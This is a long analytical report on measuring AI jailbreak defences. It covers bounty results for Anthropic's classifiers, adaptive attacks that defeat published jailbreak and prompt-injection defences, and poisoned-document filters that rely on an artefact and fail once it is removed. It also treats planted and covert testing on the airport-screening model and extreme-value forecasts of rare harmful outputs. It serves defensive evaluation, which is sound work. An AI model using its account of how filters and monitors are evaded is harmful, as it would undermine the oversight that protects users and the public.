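| Discoveries per thousand queries | How often does this group's searching turn up a strategy that works on most questions? |
| Hours to a universal jailbreak | How much skilled work does such a strategy cost? |

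Success rate per prompt is the easiest measure to collect. In November 2026, the company Gray Swan ran a public contest in which 4,508 people sent 5.7 million messages to 26 models. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* reports that 2.8% of attempts succeeded overall, ranging from 0.3% for the most resistant model to 11.4% for the least. Only 1,179 people, about a quarter, had any success, and they averaged 133 breaks each. The overall rate therefore doesn't describe the typical entrant, who had no success, or the best ones.

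A low success rate per prompt also gives little protection against someone who keeps trying. If each attempt has a 1% chance of success, 392 attempts have a 98% chance of at least one success. Chouldechova and colleagues use 392 because an earlier study sampled that many answers per request for one attack method and only one for a rival, then reported success rates of 89% and 31%. They also sent requests without a jailbreak to an older Llama model, 50 times each, at a setting that makes its answers more random. For 83% of the requests, at least one answer counted as harmful. In another study of the same model, which used a somewhat different grader, the best of 17 jailbreak methods scored 88%.

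Anthropic's current design had 0.005 discoveries per thousand queries in testing, while Gray Swan's contest had 28 breaks per thousand messages. Much of that gap, a factor of more than 5,000, exists because the two count different events, and discoveries are much rarer than breaks. The discovery rate also depends on how red teamers work, since sending thousands of automated variations increases the number of queries much faster than the number of discoveries.

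The hours needed to find a jailbreak are a closer measure of an attacker's effort. The *Frontier AI Trends Report* from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) records universal jailbreaks in every system the institute had tested, but the expert time needed to find one for biological misuse rose 40-fold between two models released six months apart. *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025), a talk by an AISI researcher, gives the increase as 10 minutes to 7 hours. The talk also contrasts 5 hours for biological misuse with 10 minutes for other harmful content, so a figure for one domain should not be used for another. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from the research organisation FAR.AI, estimates the cost in money instead. It reports that two of four leading models could be reliably jailbroken for under $300 each, while the other two resisted jailbreaking.

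None of these statistics measures how much harm a jailbreak makes possible. *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* (Ferreira, 2026) describes a proposal from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, to grade each jailbreak by the capability it gives an attacker, its scope and how easy it is to use.

### Constitutional Classifiers and what two events can establish

Anthropic published the results of its first large test of the classifiers in early 2025. Sharma and colleagues invited 405 people, about 183 of whom actively took part, and offered up to $15,000 for a jailbreak that got the model to answer ten prohibited questions. Participants spent an estimated 4,720 hours and submitted 113 reports, but none showed the model answering all ten questions with even half the detail of an unguarded model. One report seemed to show a success, but the researchers traced it to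 a fault that let text through for a moment after the classifier had flagged it. The prototype also refused about 44% of ordinary traffic, which made it far too strict to deploy.

In January 2026, Cunningham and colleagues reported on four classifier designs. The older design uses separate classifiers for the user's input and the model's output. The exchange classifier reads the output together with the input, which makes disguised answers easier to recognise but takes 50% more compute. The two-stage system reduces compute by using a small classifier to screen all traffic and pass about a tenth of it to a larger one. In the production system, the first stage is a probe, a classifier that reads the guarded model's internal activity and needs very little compute. This system uses 3.5% as much compute as the older design, and its flag rate was 0.05% in a month of trials on real traffic.

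The red teamers tried to get answers to eight questions. Cunningham and colleagues counted an attack as a high-risk vulnerability when it answered more than five of them with at least half the unguarded model's score. The last column of the table gives a 95% interval for each rate, on the assumption that discoveries follow a Poisson distribution.

| System | Queries | High-risk vulnerabilities | Per thousand queries | 95% interval |
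|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older two-classifier design | 695,000 | 13 | 0.019 | 0.010 to 0.032 |
| Exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 0.009 | 0.001 to 0.032 |
| Two-stage system | 569,000 | 5 | 0.009 | 0.003 to 0.021 |
| Production system | 198,000 | 1 | 0.005 | 0.0001 to 0.028 |

The interval for the exchange classifier is wide because it rests on only two discoveries. An expected count anywhere from 0.24 to 7.2 could plausibly have produced two, and dividing those limits by 226 thousand queries gives the range in the table. The classifier's measured rate is less than half that of the older design, but its upper limit is the same. If the two designs were equally robust, chance alone would produce a split at least this favourable to the new one about a quarter of the time. An 80% chance of confirming a difference of this size at the usual significance level would require about 2.3 million queries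 per system, ten times what the exchange classifier received.

The single vulnerability found in the production system is also weak evidence of improvement. If that system were no better than the older design, a result this good would still occur about 15% of the time. Pooling the three newer systems gives 8 discoveries in 993,000 queries, which lowers that probability to between 4% and 5%. This is moderate evidence that the redesigns helped as a group, but the data are too limited to rank them reliably.

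Even these intervals are probably too narrow, because one red teamer can turn a single idea into several related discoveries. Anthropic also changed the conditions for the last two systems. It replaced four of the eight questions, raised the top reward to $35,000, gave participants sample questions with their rubrics, and stopped deducting queries from a credit allowance. Better rewards and information should make discoveries more frequent, which would favour the newer systems in a comparison. Removing the allowance could instead add idle queries and lower the discovery rate, although the researchers excluded users with at most 5% of their queries blocked.

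Red teamers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the production system and found one vulnerability. Its finder took 30 hours, but that figure excludes the time spent by everyone who searched and found nothing. One discovery in 1,736 hours is compatible with a true rate anywhere from one per 310 hours to one per 69,000 hours.

No participant in the bounty programme found a universal jailbreak for the two-stage system, meaning one that got it to answer all eight questions. By the rule of three, finding none in 569,000 queries would put the rate below about 0.005 per thousand. But according to a footnote in the paper, expert red teamers outside the programme did find universal jailbreaks for this system, with substantial effort and automated tools, so the bound holds only for searches like the participants'.

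### Replayed attacks and adaptive ones

The easiest way to test a new safeguard is to replay attacks that have already succeeded. Alfano and colleagues tested their monitor this way, using attacks from an automated red-teaming agent built by Gray Swan. The agent had attacked the target model with its original safeguards and succeeded in 8.27% of attempts. The new monitor flagged most of these successes, leaving 0.56% of all attempts both successful and unflagged. The monitor's threshold allowed it to flag up to 5% of a deliberately difficult set of innocent sessions.

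That is a fifteenfold improvement per attempt, but less than a fivefold improvement when counted by harmful behaviour. Before monitoring, at least one attack had succeeded for 77 of the 88 behaviours tested. With monitoring, at least one successful attack still went unflagged for 16 of those 77. The count by behaviour matters more to an attacker who can keep trying.

Alfano and colleagues point out that the attacking agent had also received no feedback from the new monitor, so the result measures how well the monitor catches attacks designed to beat something else. *A Layered Input-Output Defense for Open-Weight Language Models under Adaptive Jailbreak Attack* (2026) explains that, unlike a fixed prompt, an attacker who reads each response can learn where the defence fails and adjust.

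In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested 12 published defences with adaptive attacks, meaning attacks tuned to each defence. The original papers for most of these defences had reported attack success rates near zero. Some of the defences address jailbreaks, and others address prompt injection, in which an outsider hides instructions in material that the model reads. Two defences that had let through as little as 1% of a fixed set of attacks let through more than 95% of the adaptive ones. For a third, the attack success rate rose from 2% to 96%. Of four separate filters, the kind of defence closest to Anthropic's classifiers, three failed more than 90% of the time and the best failed 71% of the time.

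Most of these were research prototypes or small open models, and the researchers deliberately set no tight limit on computing power, so a production classifier that has been red-teamed for months may not fail as often. But the results show that a defence that lets through 1% of a fixed set of attacks could let through almost any share of the attacks from someone who adapts. *Self-Evolving Defense* (2026) reports the same pattern for two other defences, both of which let adaptive attacks through.

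Fixed sets mislead partly because they consist of attacks that worked on earlier models, which developers know and often train on. A safeguard may therefore score well only because it has learned those particular attacks. Nasr and colleagues observe that defences with near-zero attack success rates on public sets are often among the easiest to break with new attacks. Replaying a fixed set after an update is still useful, because a safeguard that stops catching attacks it used to catch has almost certainly got worse, though a pass is much weaker evidence that it has improved.

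### No list of attacks to sample from

Nobody has a list of the attacks that people will attempt, so evaluators cannot sample attacks at random the way opinion pollsters sample from a list of voters. Statisticians call such a list a sampling frame, and it lets them generalise from a sample to a population. Every attack sample comes instead from some generator, either a group of people or a program, that produces some kinds of attack more often than others.

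Write m(a) for the probability that attack a gets past the safeguard, and g(a) for the share of the sample that the generator devotes to it. The test then measures

measured miss rate = sum over all attacks of g(a) × m(a)

In deployment, the weights would be r(a), each attack's share of real attacks. Two generators can therefore give very different miss rates for the same safeguard, and both can be correct. A developer who knew r(a) could solve this problem by reweighting the results, but learning r(a) requires a record of real attacks, which the developer doesn't have.

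Brown and colleagues put their 50 biology questions to several models using seven methods, which ranged from plain questions to elaborate attacks. GPT-5 gave the correct, harmful answer 1.3% of the time under the weakest method and 50.6% under the strongest. The methods also ranked differently from model to model. One method did no better than a plain question against GPT-5 but was the most successful against Claude 3.7 Sonnet, at 67.3%. The comparison between models depended on the method too. GPT-5 was less than half as vulnerable as Claude 3.5 Sonnet under one method (18.7% versus 46.7%) and slightly more vulnerable under another (50.6% versus 46.0%).

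An attack success rate depends as much on the number of queries allowed as on the attack method, so a published rate means little unless both are reported. Alfano and colleagues compared two automated attackers on the same 100 hacking objectives. One needed 30 queries per objective to succeed on half of them, and the other needed 131. With 256 queries per objective, the first succeeded on 84% and the second on 54%.

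A developer can avoid guessing the mixture by reporting a separate success rate for each class of attack. However real attackers choose among those classes, their average success rate cannot exceed the highest of these rates. This protects against a wrong guess about r(a), but not against a class of attack that nobody thought to include.

### Whether a strong red team gives a conservative figure

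Developers respond to the missing sampling frame by arguing that a red team more capable than any real attacker should succeed at least as often, so the measured miss rate should be, if anything, too high. Sharma and colleagues call their test conservative on these grounds. They described the system's design to participants and, for most of the programme, told them which answers had passed grading before they tried again. A real attacker without scientific training would struggle to tell a correct answer from a wrong one.

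This argument has some merit. Three quarters of the people in Gray Swan's contest achieved no breaks, although they had chosen to enter a jailbreaking competition. The attacker in Anthropic's threat model has some scientific training but not necessarily any skill with jailbreaks, and someone starting without that skill would probably do worse than a motivated bounty hunter.

But the argument requires the red team to be at least as strong as every attacker who matters, and this was not true for the two-stage system. Bounty hunters found no universal jailbreak in 569,000 queries, but more skilled people with better tools then found some. Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that participants were paid for answers with half the detail of an unguarded one, so they had little reason to look for anything more powerful, whereas someone who wants a working weapon would keep looking. Automated red teams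 are not a safe substitute for people either. On a selected set of cases, Nasr and colleagues' automated search succeeded 69% of the time, while human red teamers collectively succeeded every time.

The extra information given to red teamers may also help them less than it seems to. One of the 12 defences that Nasr and colleagues attacked depended on a prompt that attackers would not know. Automated search beat it 95% of the time with full knowledge of the defence and 76% of the time with none, so the attacker lost only about a fifth of its successes without that knowledge. Adjusting for real attackers' ignorance would have changed the result only a little in that case.

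Real attackers also don't have to find their own jailbreaks. If an expert posts a universal jailbreak on a forum, every novice who reads it succeeds as often as the expert until the developer retrains the classifier. The red team then has to match the best person who might publish a jailbreak, which is much harder than matching the typical attacker.

Even skilled red teamers who attack the classifier don't test the routes around it, such as Anthropic's contractor platforms during the lapse. In *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*, Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi (2026) object more broadly that they expect benchmark results to overestimate safety, because no list of harmful intentions is complete and a real adversary can always invent attacks the benchmark doesn't include.

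A developer can test whether its results are conservative by having a stronger team attack the system after the first one. In the two-stage system, the stronger team found more. A bounty programme had found no universal jailbreaks in that system, and the production system's record of none in 1,736 hours comes from the same kind of programme.

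## Whether results on planted threats predict results on real ones

Red teamers usually attack a system that the developer has set up for them, and both sides know it is a test. A planted test goes through the live system among ordinary traffic, so it also checks whether the safeguard is running there. But the attack is still an imitation, and a safeguard could do well on it and badly on real attacks. The best-studied case is airport security, where screeners search X-ray images of baggage for bombs that almost never appear.

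### Projecting weapons into passengers' bags

Many airports use threat image projection, which adds a stored X-ray image of a bomb, gun or knife to the images of 1% to 4% of passengers' bags. As *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data* (Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, 2025) describes, a screener who suspects something presses a button and learns at once whether the system had projected a threat. If it had, the screener checks the bag again without the added image; otherwise, staff inspect the bag further. The hits and misses give each screener a detection rate, and European Union rules require extra training for anyone whose rate falls below a set threshold.

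A detection rate can mislead on its own, because a screener who raised the alarm at every bag would catch every threat. The system can't properly measure the false alarm rate for cabin bags, since an alarm with no projected threat may be a real find. Hofer and Schwaninger (2005), in *Using threat image projection data for assessing individual screener performance*, found that the rate of such alarms ranged from 0% to 19% among 333 screeners. Some of the difference between screeners' detection rates therefore reflects how readily they raise the alarm. Screeners of hold baggage often don't see the bags themselves, so the system can show them complete prepared images. Some of these can show harmless bags, which makes it possible to measure the false alarm rate.

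### Planting threats changes how people search

People miss rare targets more often than common ones, which psychologists call the prevalence effect. According to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*, the first experiment on it found that people missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one and 30% when only 1% did. Trained baggage screeners and radiologists show the effect too.

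In signal detection theory, people might miss more targets when targets are rare because they become worse at telling them from harmless clutter, or because they demand more evidence before reporting one. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. Rarity raised the evidence people demanded by about 1.8 standard deviations and had no clear effect on their ability to tell targets from clutter. The true shift is probably smaller, because the less precise studies reported larger shifts, which suggests publication bias. If demand for evidence is the whole explanation, false alarms should fall as misses rise. In the standard model, a change that raises misses from 7% to 30% would cut false alarms from 5% to about 0.5%.

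Threat image projection changes the performance it measures because it makes threats appear more often. Screeners who see a projected weapon in one bag out of 35 have a reason to keep looking that they wouldn't have if the only threats were real bombs, which are very rare. The measured detection rate therefore applies to screeners who expect planted threats, and it might fall if the airport stopped planting them.

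Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues had students search for a letter among similar shapes (*Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, 2026). Planting extra targets raised detection of the rare real ones. In a second experiment, the students looked for either a T or an O, and the researchers varied each letter's share of the planted targets. Detection improved more for a letter with a larger share, and did not improve for a letter that was never planted. Eye tracking showed that planting drew the students' gaze towards shapes that resembled the planted target, which may explain these results.

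This affects measurement as well as training. In another of the experiments, 80% of planted targets were of one kind and 20% of another. Students found 79% of the common kind and 70% of the rarer kind, a gap of nine points, compared with about four points without planting. An evaluator who tested mainly with the common kind would overestimate detection of the rarer kind.

The evidence that planting threats improves detection is mixed. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that, of seven remedies in an earlier study, only bursts of frequent targets with feedback helped, and they also raised false alarms. Becker and colleagues saw no such rise, but false alarms in their experiments were so rare that a change would have been hard to see. In breast screening, *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* (2016) found that planted cases did not improve sensitivity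 over double screening, in which two people examine each image.

A long quiet period can make the people who review an AI classifier's flags less alert, though it doesn't affect a classifier that judges each exchange separately against a fixed threshold. In the earlier example of a very good classifier, only one flag in 5,000 was a real attack. Targets were far more common in most of the experiments that Caruso and colleagues combined, typically 2% to 5% of what participants saw. A developer could plant attacks in one of every 50 cases that reviewers read. This would measure how well the reviewers detect attacks and probably improve their detection, but the result would hold only while the planting continued, and mainly for the kinds of attack planted.

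### Over a million projected threats

Buser and colleagues studied 1,199,838 projected threats shown to 728 cabin baggage screeners at one European airport between July 2015 and June 2019. They looked first at reliability, which is the share of the variation in screeners' scores that comes from real differences between them. To estimate it, they split each screener's results randomly into two halves and measured how closely the halves agreed across screeners. If r is the reliability of a single projected threat, then

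reliability of n threats = n × r / (1 + (n − 1) × r)

In the first half-year r was about 0.024, so a single result was almost useless for judging a screener. A reliability of 0.7, which is enough to roughly separate better performers from worse ones, required 93 results. A reliability of 0.8, the recommended minimum for decisions that affect individuals, required 159, and 0.9 required 357.

By the last half-year, a reliability of 0.7 required 189 results per screener, and 0.9 would have required 728, more than any screener had. Detection rates had risen over the four years, so there was less difference between screeners to measure. The researchers could not tell whether the screeners had become more skilled or had learned to recognise the images, even though the airport replaced at least 10% of them each year. They conclude that about 100 projected threats per screener are enough for 0.7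 if average detection stays below 90%, and advise airports to replace the easiest images as detection approaches that level.

The same problem probably explains why detection rates were unreliable in Hofer and Schwaninger's earlier data on cabin baggage. The correlation between rates on odd and even days was only 0.33 after seven months, and no way of splitting the data gave more than 0.58. For hold baggage, the correlation between odd and even days was 0.70 after one month and 0.94 after sixteen. Detection was close to its maximum for cabin bags, but the hold baggage images were harder. They were also prepared in advance, so the difficulty of a threat did not depend on whose bag it appeared in.

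The figure of 100 concerns telling many screeners apart, so it does not apply to an AI classifier. If one classifier catches 80 of 100 planted attacks, its true detection rate on such attacks could be between about 71% and 87%.

### Testing the tests with real prohibited items

Consistent scores could still measure the wrong thing. To check, Buser and colleagues compared them with the results of covert tests, in which people working for the airport tried to carry real prohibited items through security in their baggage. The abstract gives 1,184 covert tests, the methods section gives both 1,184 and 1,194, and the counts by type of item add up to 1,483. The paper doesn't explain the differences.

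Screeners who were better at finding projected threats were also better at finding real items in covert tests. When a screener's detection rate for projected threats was one standard deviation higher, the odds of passing a covert test were about 1.46 times as high (the text has 1.48, but the fitted coefficient gives 1.46). The average detection rate in covert tests was 79%, so a screener one standard deviation above average on projected threats would catch about 85% of the real items, and a screener one standard deviation below would catch about 72%.

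That relationship is real but moderate, and the difficulty of the covert test mattered more. In the paper's model, an average screener at the main checkpoint would find a gun in 82% of the easiest tests, 61% of the middle class and 35% of the hardest. However, the airport's staff reviewed each test's difficulty after they knew the outcome, and may have rated missed items as harder for that reason.

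Each screener's score in the study came from the half-years before and after the covert test, so the study shows an association but doesn't show that scores can forecast test results. For instance, a screener who failed a covert test and then took more care would have raised the score used to "predict" that failure. The scores were also based on an average of 1,072 projected threats per screener, ten times the number the researchers recommend for reliability, and a score based on 100 would probably predict less well.

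Earlier evidence was weaker. Buser and colleagues cite a 2017 study by Mitroff, Ericson and Sharpe, which found a correlation of 0.31 between projected-threat scores and covert tests in one dataset and none in another. Low correlations are to be expected when each screener takes only a few covert tests, because chance then dominates the covert score:

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of planted score × reliability of covert score)

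If the planted score had a reliability of 0.7 and the covert score 0.2, even a perfect underlying relationship would appear as a correlation of 0.37. A correlation of 0.31 could therefore reflect a strong relationship, and a small dataset could easily fail to detect that relationship. But these reliabilities are illustrative, and the null result may also mean that the planted test was a poor measure at that airport.

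Screeners detected a larger share of projected threats than of covert items. Buser and colleagues warn that a screener who detects 90% of projected threats should not be expected to stop 90% of actual ones. The results support using planted threats to compare screeners or track performance over time, but not treating the miss rate on planted threats as the miss rate on real ones.

Even covert airport security tests are imitations, since an auditor who follows the airport's protocol may hide things differently from a terrorist. There are too few real bombers to check whether screeners catch them as often as they catch auditors.

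### Caught for the wrong reason

A projected image can contain an artefact, a visible sign of how it was made, and a screener who notices the artefact gets credit for finding the weapon. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022), in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, had 51 screeners rate 600 projected images from their own airport. The screeners judged that 24% contained an artefact, usually because the weapon seemed to pass through a solid object or lay at an odd angle to the items around it. They judged that 26% showed an implausible scenario, such as a gun on top of a small purse, where nobody would hide one. They found at least one of these faults in 34% of the images. The rate was 65% for threats projected onto loose items in a tray and 8% for threats projected onto bags.

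In *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening* (2025), the same researchers showed the images to 83 other screeners to find out how much artefacts help. Odd angles made weapons easier to find, probably because a misaligned object catches the eye before the viewer knows what it is. Weapons that passed through other objects were no easier to find, perhaps because people notice that fault only after they have spotted the weapon. The airport's miss rate would have been an estimated 12.8% without the odd angles, compared with 11.7% with them.

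The choice of bag mattered much more than technical flaws in the images. When Riz à Porta and colleagues left out images of simple, uncluttered baggage, detection fell by about 10 percentage points. A terrorist would presumably choose a cluttered bag, whereas the projection system picks bags at random, so most of the overestimate seems to come from easy cases. The ratings covered only artefacts that screeners consciously recognised, so subtler ones may also have helped them detect the planted threats.

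Software can depend on an artefact far more heavily. Kumar and Sahaym (2026), in *Ranking Is Not Deciding*, studied filters for AI systems that look up documents before they answer. The filters are supposed to remove false documents that an attacker has planted in the collection. Many researchers test their filters with PoisonedRAG, a published attack whose code puts the target question, word for word, at the start of every false document.

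Kumar and Sahaym built a trivial detector that looked for little more than the user's question in the document, and it missed none of the false documents. When they deleted the copied question from those documents and changed nothing else, the detector missed 88%. RAGuard, a published filter, went from missing 19% to 76%, with almost the same false alarm rate. The edited documents remained a threat, because the system still retrieved 93% of them for their target questions. Of 21 published evaluations of such defences, at least eight used attacks that contained the copied question.

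A filter that still works after one cue is removed may be relying on another. The filter in TrustRAG, another published defence, missed only 7% of the false documents that lacked the copied question. But in a medical collection, where the false documents were much shorter than the genuine ones, padding the false ones with shuffled words raised its miss rate from zero to 83%.

One of the researchers' own detectors failed in a way that resembles the airport results. After the padding, it still ranked documents well, scoring a false document above a genuine one about 95% of the time, but at the threshold set for deployment it missed 99% of false documents. Resetting the threshold to allow 5% false alarms reduced the miss rate to 32%. Results from four document collections may not hold for others, and the two cues the researchers measured did not reliably predict how well an individual filter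 would perform.

Planted attacks on an AI assistant could contain similar cues. They might all come from new accounts, share the style of the model that wrote them, or arrive without the ordinary conversation that surrounds a real user's requests. A developer can look for such cues by training a simple model to identify planted attacks using features that should be irrelevant, such as length, formatting and account age. If the model succeeds, the developer can remove the cue, keep the request the same and rerun the safeguard test. Any rise in the miss rate shows how much the safeguard had relied on the cue.

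Tests of AI safeguards also have a source of error that airport tests don't. A bomb image projected onto an airport X-ray is harmless however realistic it looks, but a realistic request for a weapon could produce a dangerous answer. If the developer makes the request harmless, the classifier may be right to let it through, and the test will wrongly count a miss. One solution is to send a prohibited request and divert any answer to secure storage. The diversion must happen after all the safeguards have run, since an account with special handling may not be protected in the same way as a customer's.

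### Using the same design for an AI safeguard

The airport design combines planted tests in live operation, covert tests by people the staff don't recognise, and a comparison of the two.

To run the planted tests, a developer would list every route to the model, including the public app, the API, resellers and contractor platforms, and send attacks through each from ordinary-looking accounts. A complete failure is easy to detect because a classifier that is off misses every attack. If a working classifier flags 99% of such attacks, it misses a single attack 1% of the time and two unrelated attacks in a row 0.01% of the time. With one planted attack a day on each route, a developer would detect a lapse like Anthropic's within days.

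Detecting a gradual decline takes more tests. Suppose an update raises the miss rate on planted attacks from 1% to 5%. If the developer sends 200 varied attacks after each update and investigates when six or more get through, it has a better than 90% chance of noticing the increase. If the miss rate were still 1%, it would investigate less than 2% of the time. As with other synthetic tests, the planted attacks must stay out of the classifier's training data.

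Covert testers would open their own accounts, pay as ordinary customers do and try to get prohibited help by any method they chose. Only a few people at the company would know about the test. Airports use covert tests partly because threat images projected onto X-ray screens test only how well staff read X-rays, while a person carrying a hidden weapon also tests bag searches and pat-downs. A covert tester of an AI service would likewise test account checks, slower monitoring, human review and bans. The testers would need to be vetted and to stop at the first sign of success, because a successful test could give them dangerous information.

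A developer can't copy the airport comparison exactly, because it has a few classifiers rather than hundreds of screeners. It could instead compare routes, types of attack or successive versions of the safeguard, and check whether those with the highest miss rates on planted threats also have the highest miss rates in covert tests. With two or three covert tests in each group, chance would hide all but the strongest relationship.

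The developer can also use the covert tests to correct the miss rate estimated from planted attacks. Suppose 20 of 1,000 planted attacks get through, and 10 of 100 covert ones do too. The covert miss rate is then five times the planted rate, with a 95% interval from about 2.4 to 10. If the planted rate later rises to 3%, the best guess for the covert rate is 15%, with a plausible range of 7% to 31%. This assumes that the ratio stays the same. Adaptive attackers could change it, so the developer would have to keep repeating the covert tests.

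| Fault | Planted tests | Covert tests |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier off on a listed route | Found within days | Found if a tester uses that route |
| Update weakens detection of known attacks | Found with a few hundred tests | Usually too few tests to notice |
| Reviewers overlook real flags | Found if planted attacks reach their queue | Found if testers get flagged |
| Route missing from the developer's list | Not found | Found if a tester discovers it |
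| Attack method that nobody has imagined | Not found | Not found |

This design cannot fix the problem in the last row, but covert tests give some idea of how incomplete the planted set is. The developer can count how many of the covert testers' successes used a method that the set lacked. Four out of ten would mean the set is missing a great deal. Even if the count is zero out of ten, new methods could still account for up to 26% of such testers' successes, at 95% confidence.

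## Forecasting the worst case with extreme-value statistics

Most tests record only whether an attack got through. An attack that nearly worked counts the same as one that never came close, which is partly why 30,000 clean tests can't show that the miss rate is below about 1 in 10,000. Extreme-value statistics uses the attacks that nearly worked. If each test is scored by how close the system came to failing, the highest scores in a small set of tests can suggest how high scores would go in a much larger set.

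Engineers use extreme-value theory to estimate the size of a once-in-a-thousand-years flood from a century of river levels, and insurers use it to estimate very large losses. Both care about events more extreme than any in their data.

### Why maxima follow so few laws

The average of many independent measurements roughly follows a normal distribution, for almost any distribution of the individual measurements. The Fisher–Tippett–Gnedenko theorem is a similar result for the largest of many measurements. If the distribution of the maximum, suitably shifted and rescaled, approaches a fixed distribution as the number of measurements grows, that fixed distribution must be one of three types.

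Only a few limiting distributions are possible for a maximum because a maximum can be worked out in stages. The highest of a million scores is also the highest of the maxima of 1,000 batches of 1,000. So if the batch maxima follow a limiting distribution, the maximum of those maxima must follow the same distribution, apart from a shift and a change of scale. Very few distributions have this property. One is the Gumbel distribution, for which the chance of a value of at most x is exp(−e^(−x)). For the largest of k such values, the chance is that expression to the power k, which equals exp(−e^(−(x − log k))), the original curve shifted right by log k.

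The three types correspond to three kinds of tail, and a single number ξ, the shape parameter, tells them apart.

| Tail | ξ | Effect on the maximum of ten times as many draws | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Light (Gumbel) | 0 | Rises by a roughly constant amount | Exponential distribution |
| Heavy (Fréchet) | Above 0 | Grows by a roughly constant factor | Pareto distribution, often used for wealth |
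| Bounded (Weibull) | Below 0 | Closes a roughly constant share of the gap to a ceiling | Uniform distribution |

Keeping only the maximum of each batch wastes data, so statisticians often use every value above a high threshold. Under similar conditions, the amount y by which such values exceed the threshold approximately follows the generalized Pareto distribution:

chance that the excess is greater than y = (1 + ξy/σ)^(−1/ξ)

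Here σ sets the scale and ξ is the same shape parameter as before. When ξ is zero, the formula becomes e^(−y/σ), so the logarithm of the chance falls linearly as y rises.

The shape ξ has a large effect on long extrapolations. Suppose one score in 100 exceeds the threshold, and the scale σ is 1. The score that one in 100,000 exceeds is then 6.9 above the threshold if ξ is 0, 21 above if ξ is 0.28, and 3.1 above if ξ is −0.28.

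### Fitting a line to the near misses

*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) applies this theory to language models. It measures near misses by elicitation probability, p, the probability that a single sampled response to a given query shows the harmful behaviour. (This p is unrelated to the p for prevalence.) A query that a model refuses once may still have a p well above zero, as the repeated requests to an older Llama model showed.

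Probabilities can't exceed 1, which makes a straight line a poor description of their upper end. Jones and colleagues therefore convert each p to a score with no upper or lower limit:

score = −log(−log p)

Using natural logarithms, a p of 1 in a million has a score of −2.63, 1 in 10,000 has −2.22, 50% has 0.37, and 99% has 4.60.

The method assumes that the scores have a light tail. If S(x) is the survival probability, meaning the share of queries that score above x, then for high scores

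log S(x) = a·x + b

with a negative, because fewer queries reach higher scores. The developer takes the ten highest scores in the evaluation set, plots them against the logarithm of their survival probability, and fits a straight line by least squares. To forecast the worst of n queries, the developer finds the score Q that one query in n exceeds. Its survival probability is 1/n, so

−log n = a·Q + b

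Q = −(log n + b) / a

and the forecast probability is exp(−e^(−Q)). The formula in the paper has log n − b in the bracket, which doesn't follow from the line before it and appears to be a slip. Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, give the version with the plus sign.

Suppose the worst query in 100 has a p of 1 in a million, and the worst in 1,000 has a p of 1 in 10,000. The line through these two points has a ≈ −5.68 and b ≈ −19.5, so the forecast p for the worst of 100,000 queries is about 1.7%. (The formula as printed would give 99.6%.) A quicker way to get the same forecast is to write the two probabilities as powers of ten. Their exponents are −6 and −4, so ten times as many queries divides the exponent by 1.5. Dividing by 1.5 again gives −2.67 for 10,000 queries, and once more gives −1.78 for 100,000, which is about 1.7%.

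If a developer sent each of the 1,000 evaluation queries once, almost certainly none would work. Yet the most effective of 100,000 queries of the same kind is forecast to work about once in 60 tries.

The example also shows that the forecast depends heavily on a few values. If the worst query in 1,000 had a p of 1 in 100,000, the forecast would drop from 1.7% to 0.03%. If it had a p of 1 in 1,000, the forecast would rise to 18%. Fitting the line to ten points instead of two makes it more stable, but Jones and colleagues acknowledge that the forecast is still sensitive to which queries happen to be in the evaluation set.

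The theorem doesn't determine which of the three tails these scores should have. Jones and colleagues argue for the light tail by analogy. Language models' prediction error falls along a regular curve as developers train them with more computing power. Picking the best of n queries is also a kind of optimisation, so it might follow a similar curve. The analogy is a reason to try a straight line, but only tests can show whether it fits.

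### Three measures of deployment risk

The fitted line can answer several questions about a deployment. The last column continues the example.

| Measure | Question | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Worst-query risk | How often does the most effective of n queries work? | 1.7% of the time, for 100,000 queries |
| Behaviour frequency | What share of queries have a p above a chosen threshold? | One in 2.6 million, for a threshold of 10% |
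| Aggregate risk | If each of n queries is sent once, how likely is at least one harmful answer? | Roughly 10%, for 100,000 queries |

Aggregate risk is one minus the product of all the individual chances of failure:

aggregate risk = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ)

Aggregate risk is several times the worst-query risk here because many slightly weaker queries also have a chance of working. Jones and colleagues found that aggregate risk can be high even when no single query works often. An attacker who wants one answer and can send thousands of different queries therefore doesn't need a reliable jailbreak. Worst-query risk matters more when someone finds the best query and posts it for others to reuse.

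### Testing the forecasts

Jones and colleagues tested the method on 19 questions about dangerous chemicals and biological agents. For each question, a helpful-only model wrote 100,000 queries meant to draw out the answer, and the researchers removed any that contained a keyword from that answer. The targets were Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and the base models behind them. In most experiments, p was the probability that the target would give one particular sentence containing the harmful information. A single pass through the model gives this probability exactly, however small it is, so they could check their forecasts against the true values.

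The evaluation sets held 100 to 1,000 queries and the deployment sets 10,000 to 90,000. For worst-query risk, 72% of the straight-line forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. The baseline was a log-normal method, which fits a normal curve to all the scores and so relies mostly on ordinary queries. The straight-line forecasts were too low 34% of the time and the log-normal ones 72% of the time. Underestimates are the more dangerous error because they would make a system look safer than it is.

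The paper's introduction gives a higher success rate, with 86% of forecasts within a factor of ten. That figure covers only forecasts for 90,000 queries made from evaluation sets of 900, whereas the 72% covers all combinations of sizes.

The forecasts were off by an average of about 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of 50. Since 72% of them were off by less than one order of magnitude, the rest must have been off by more than three on average. Most of the probabilities were tiny, so even these errors rarely amounted to more than a few percentage points. But a developer who needs to know whether a risk is 1 in 1,000 or 1 in a million could not rely on a single forecast.

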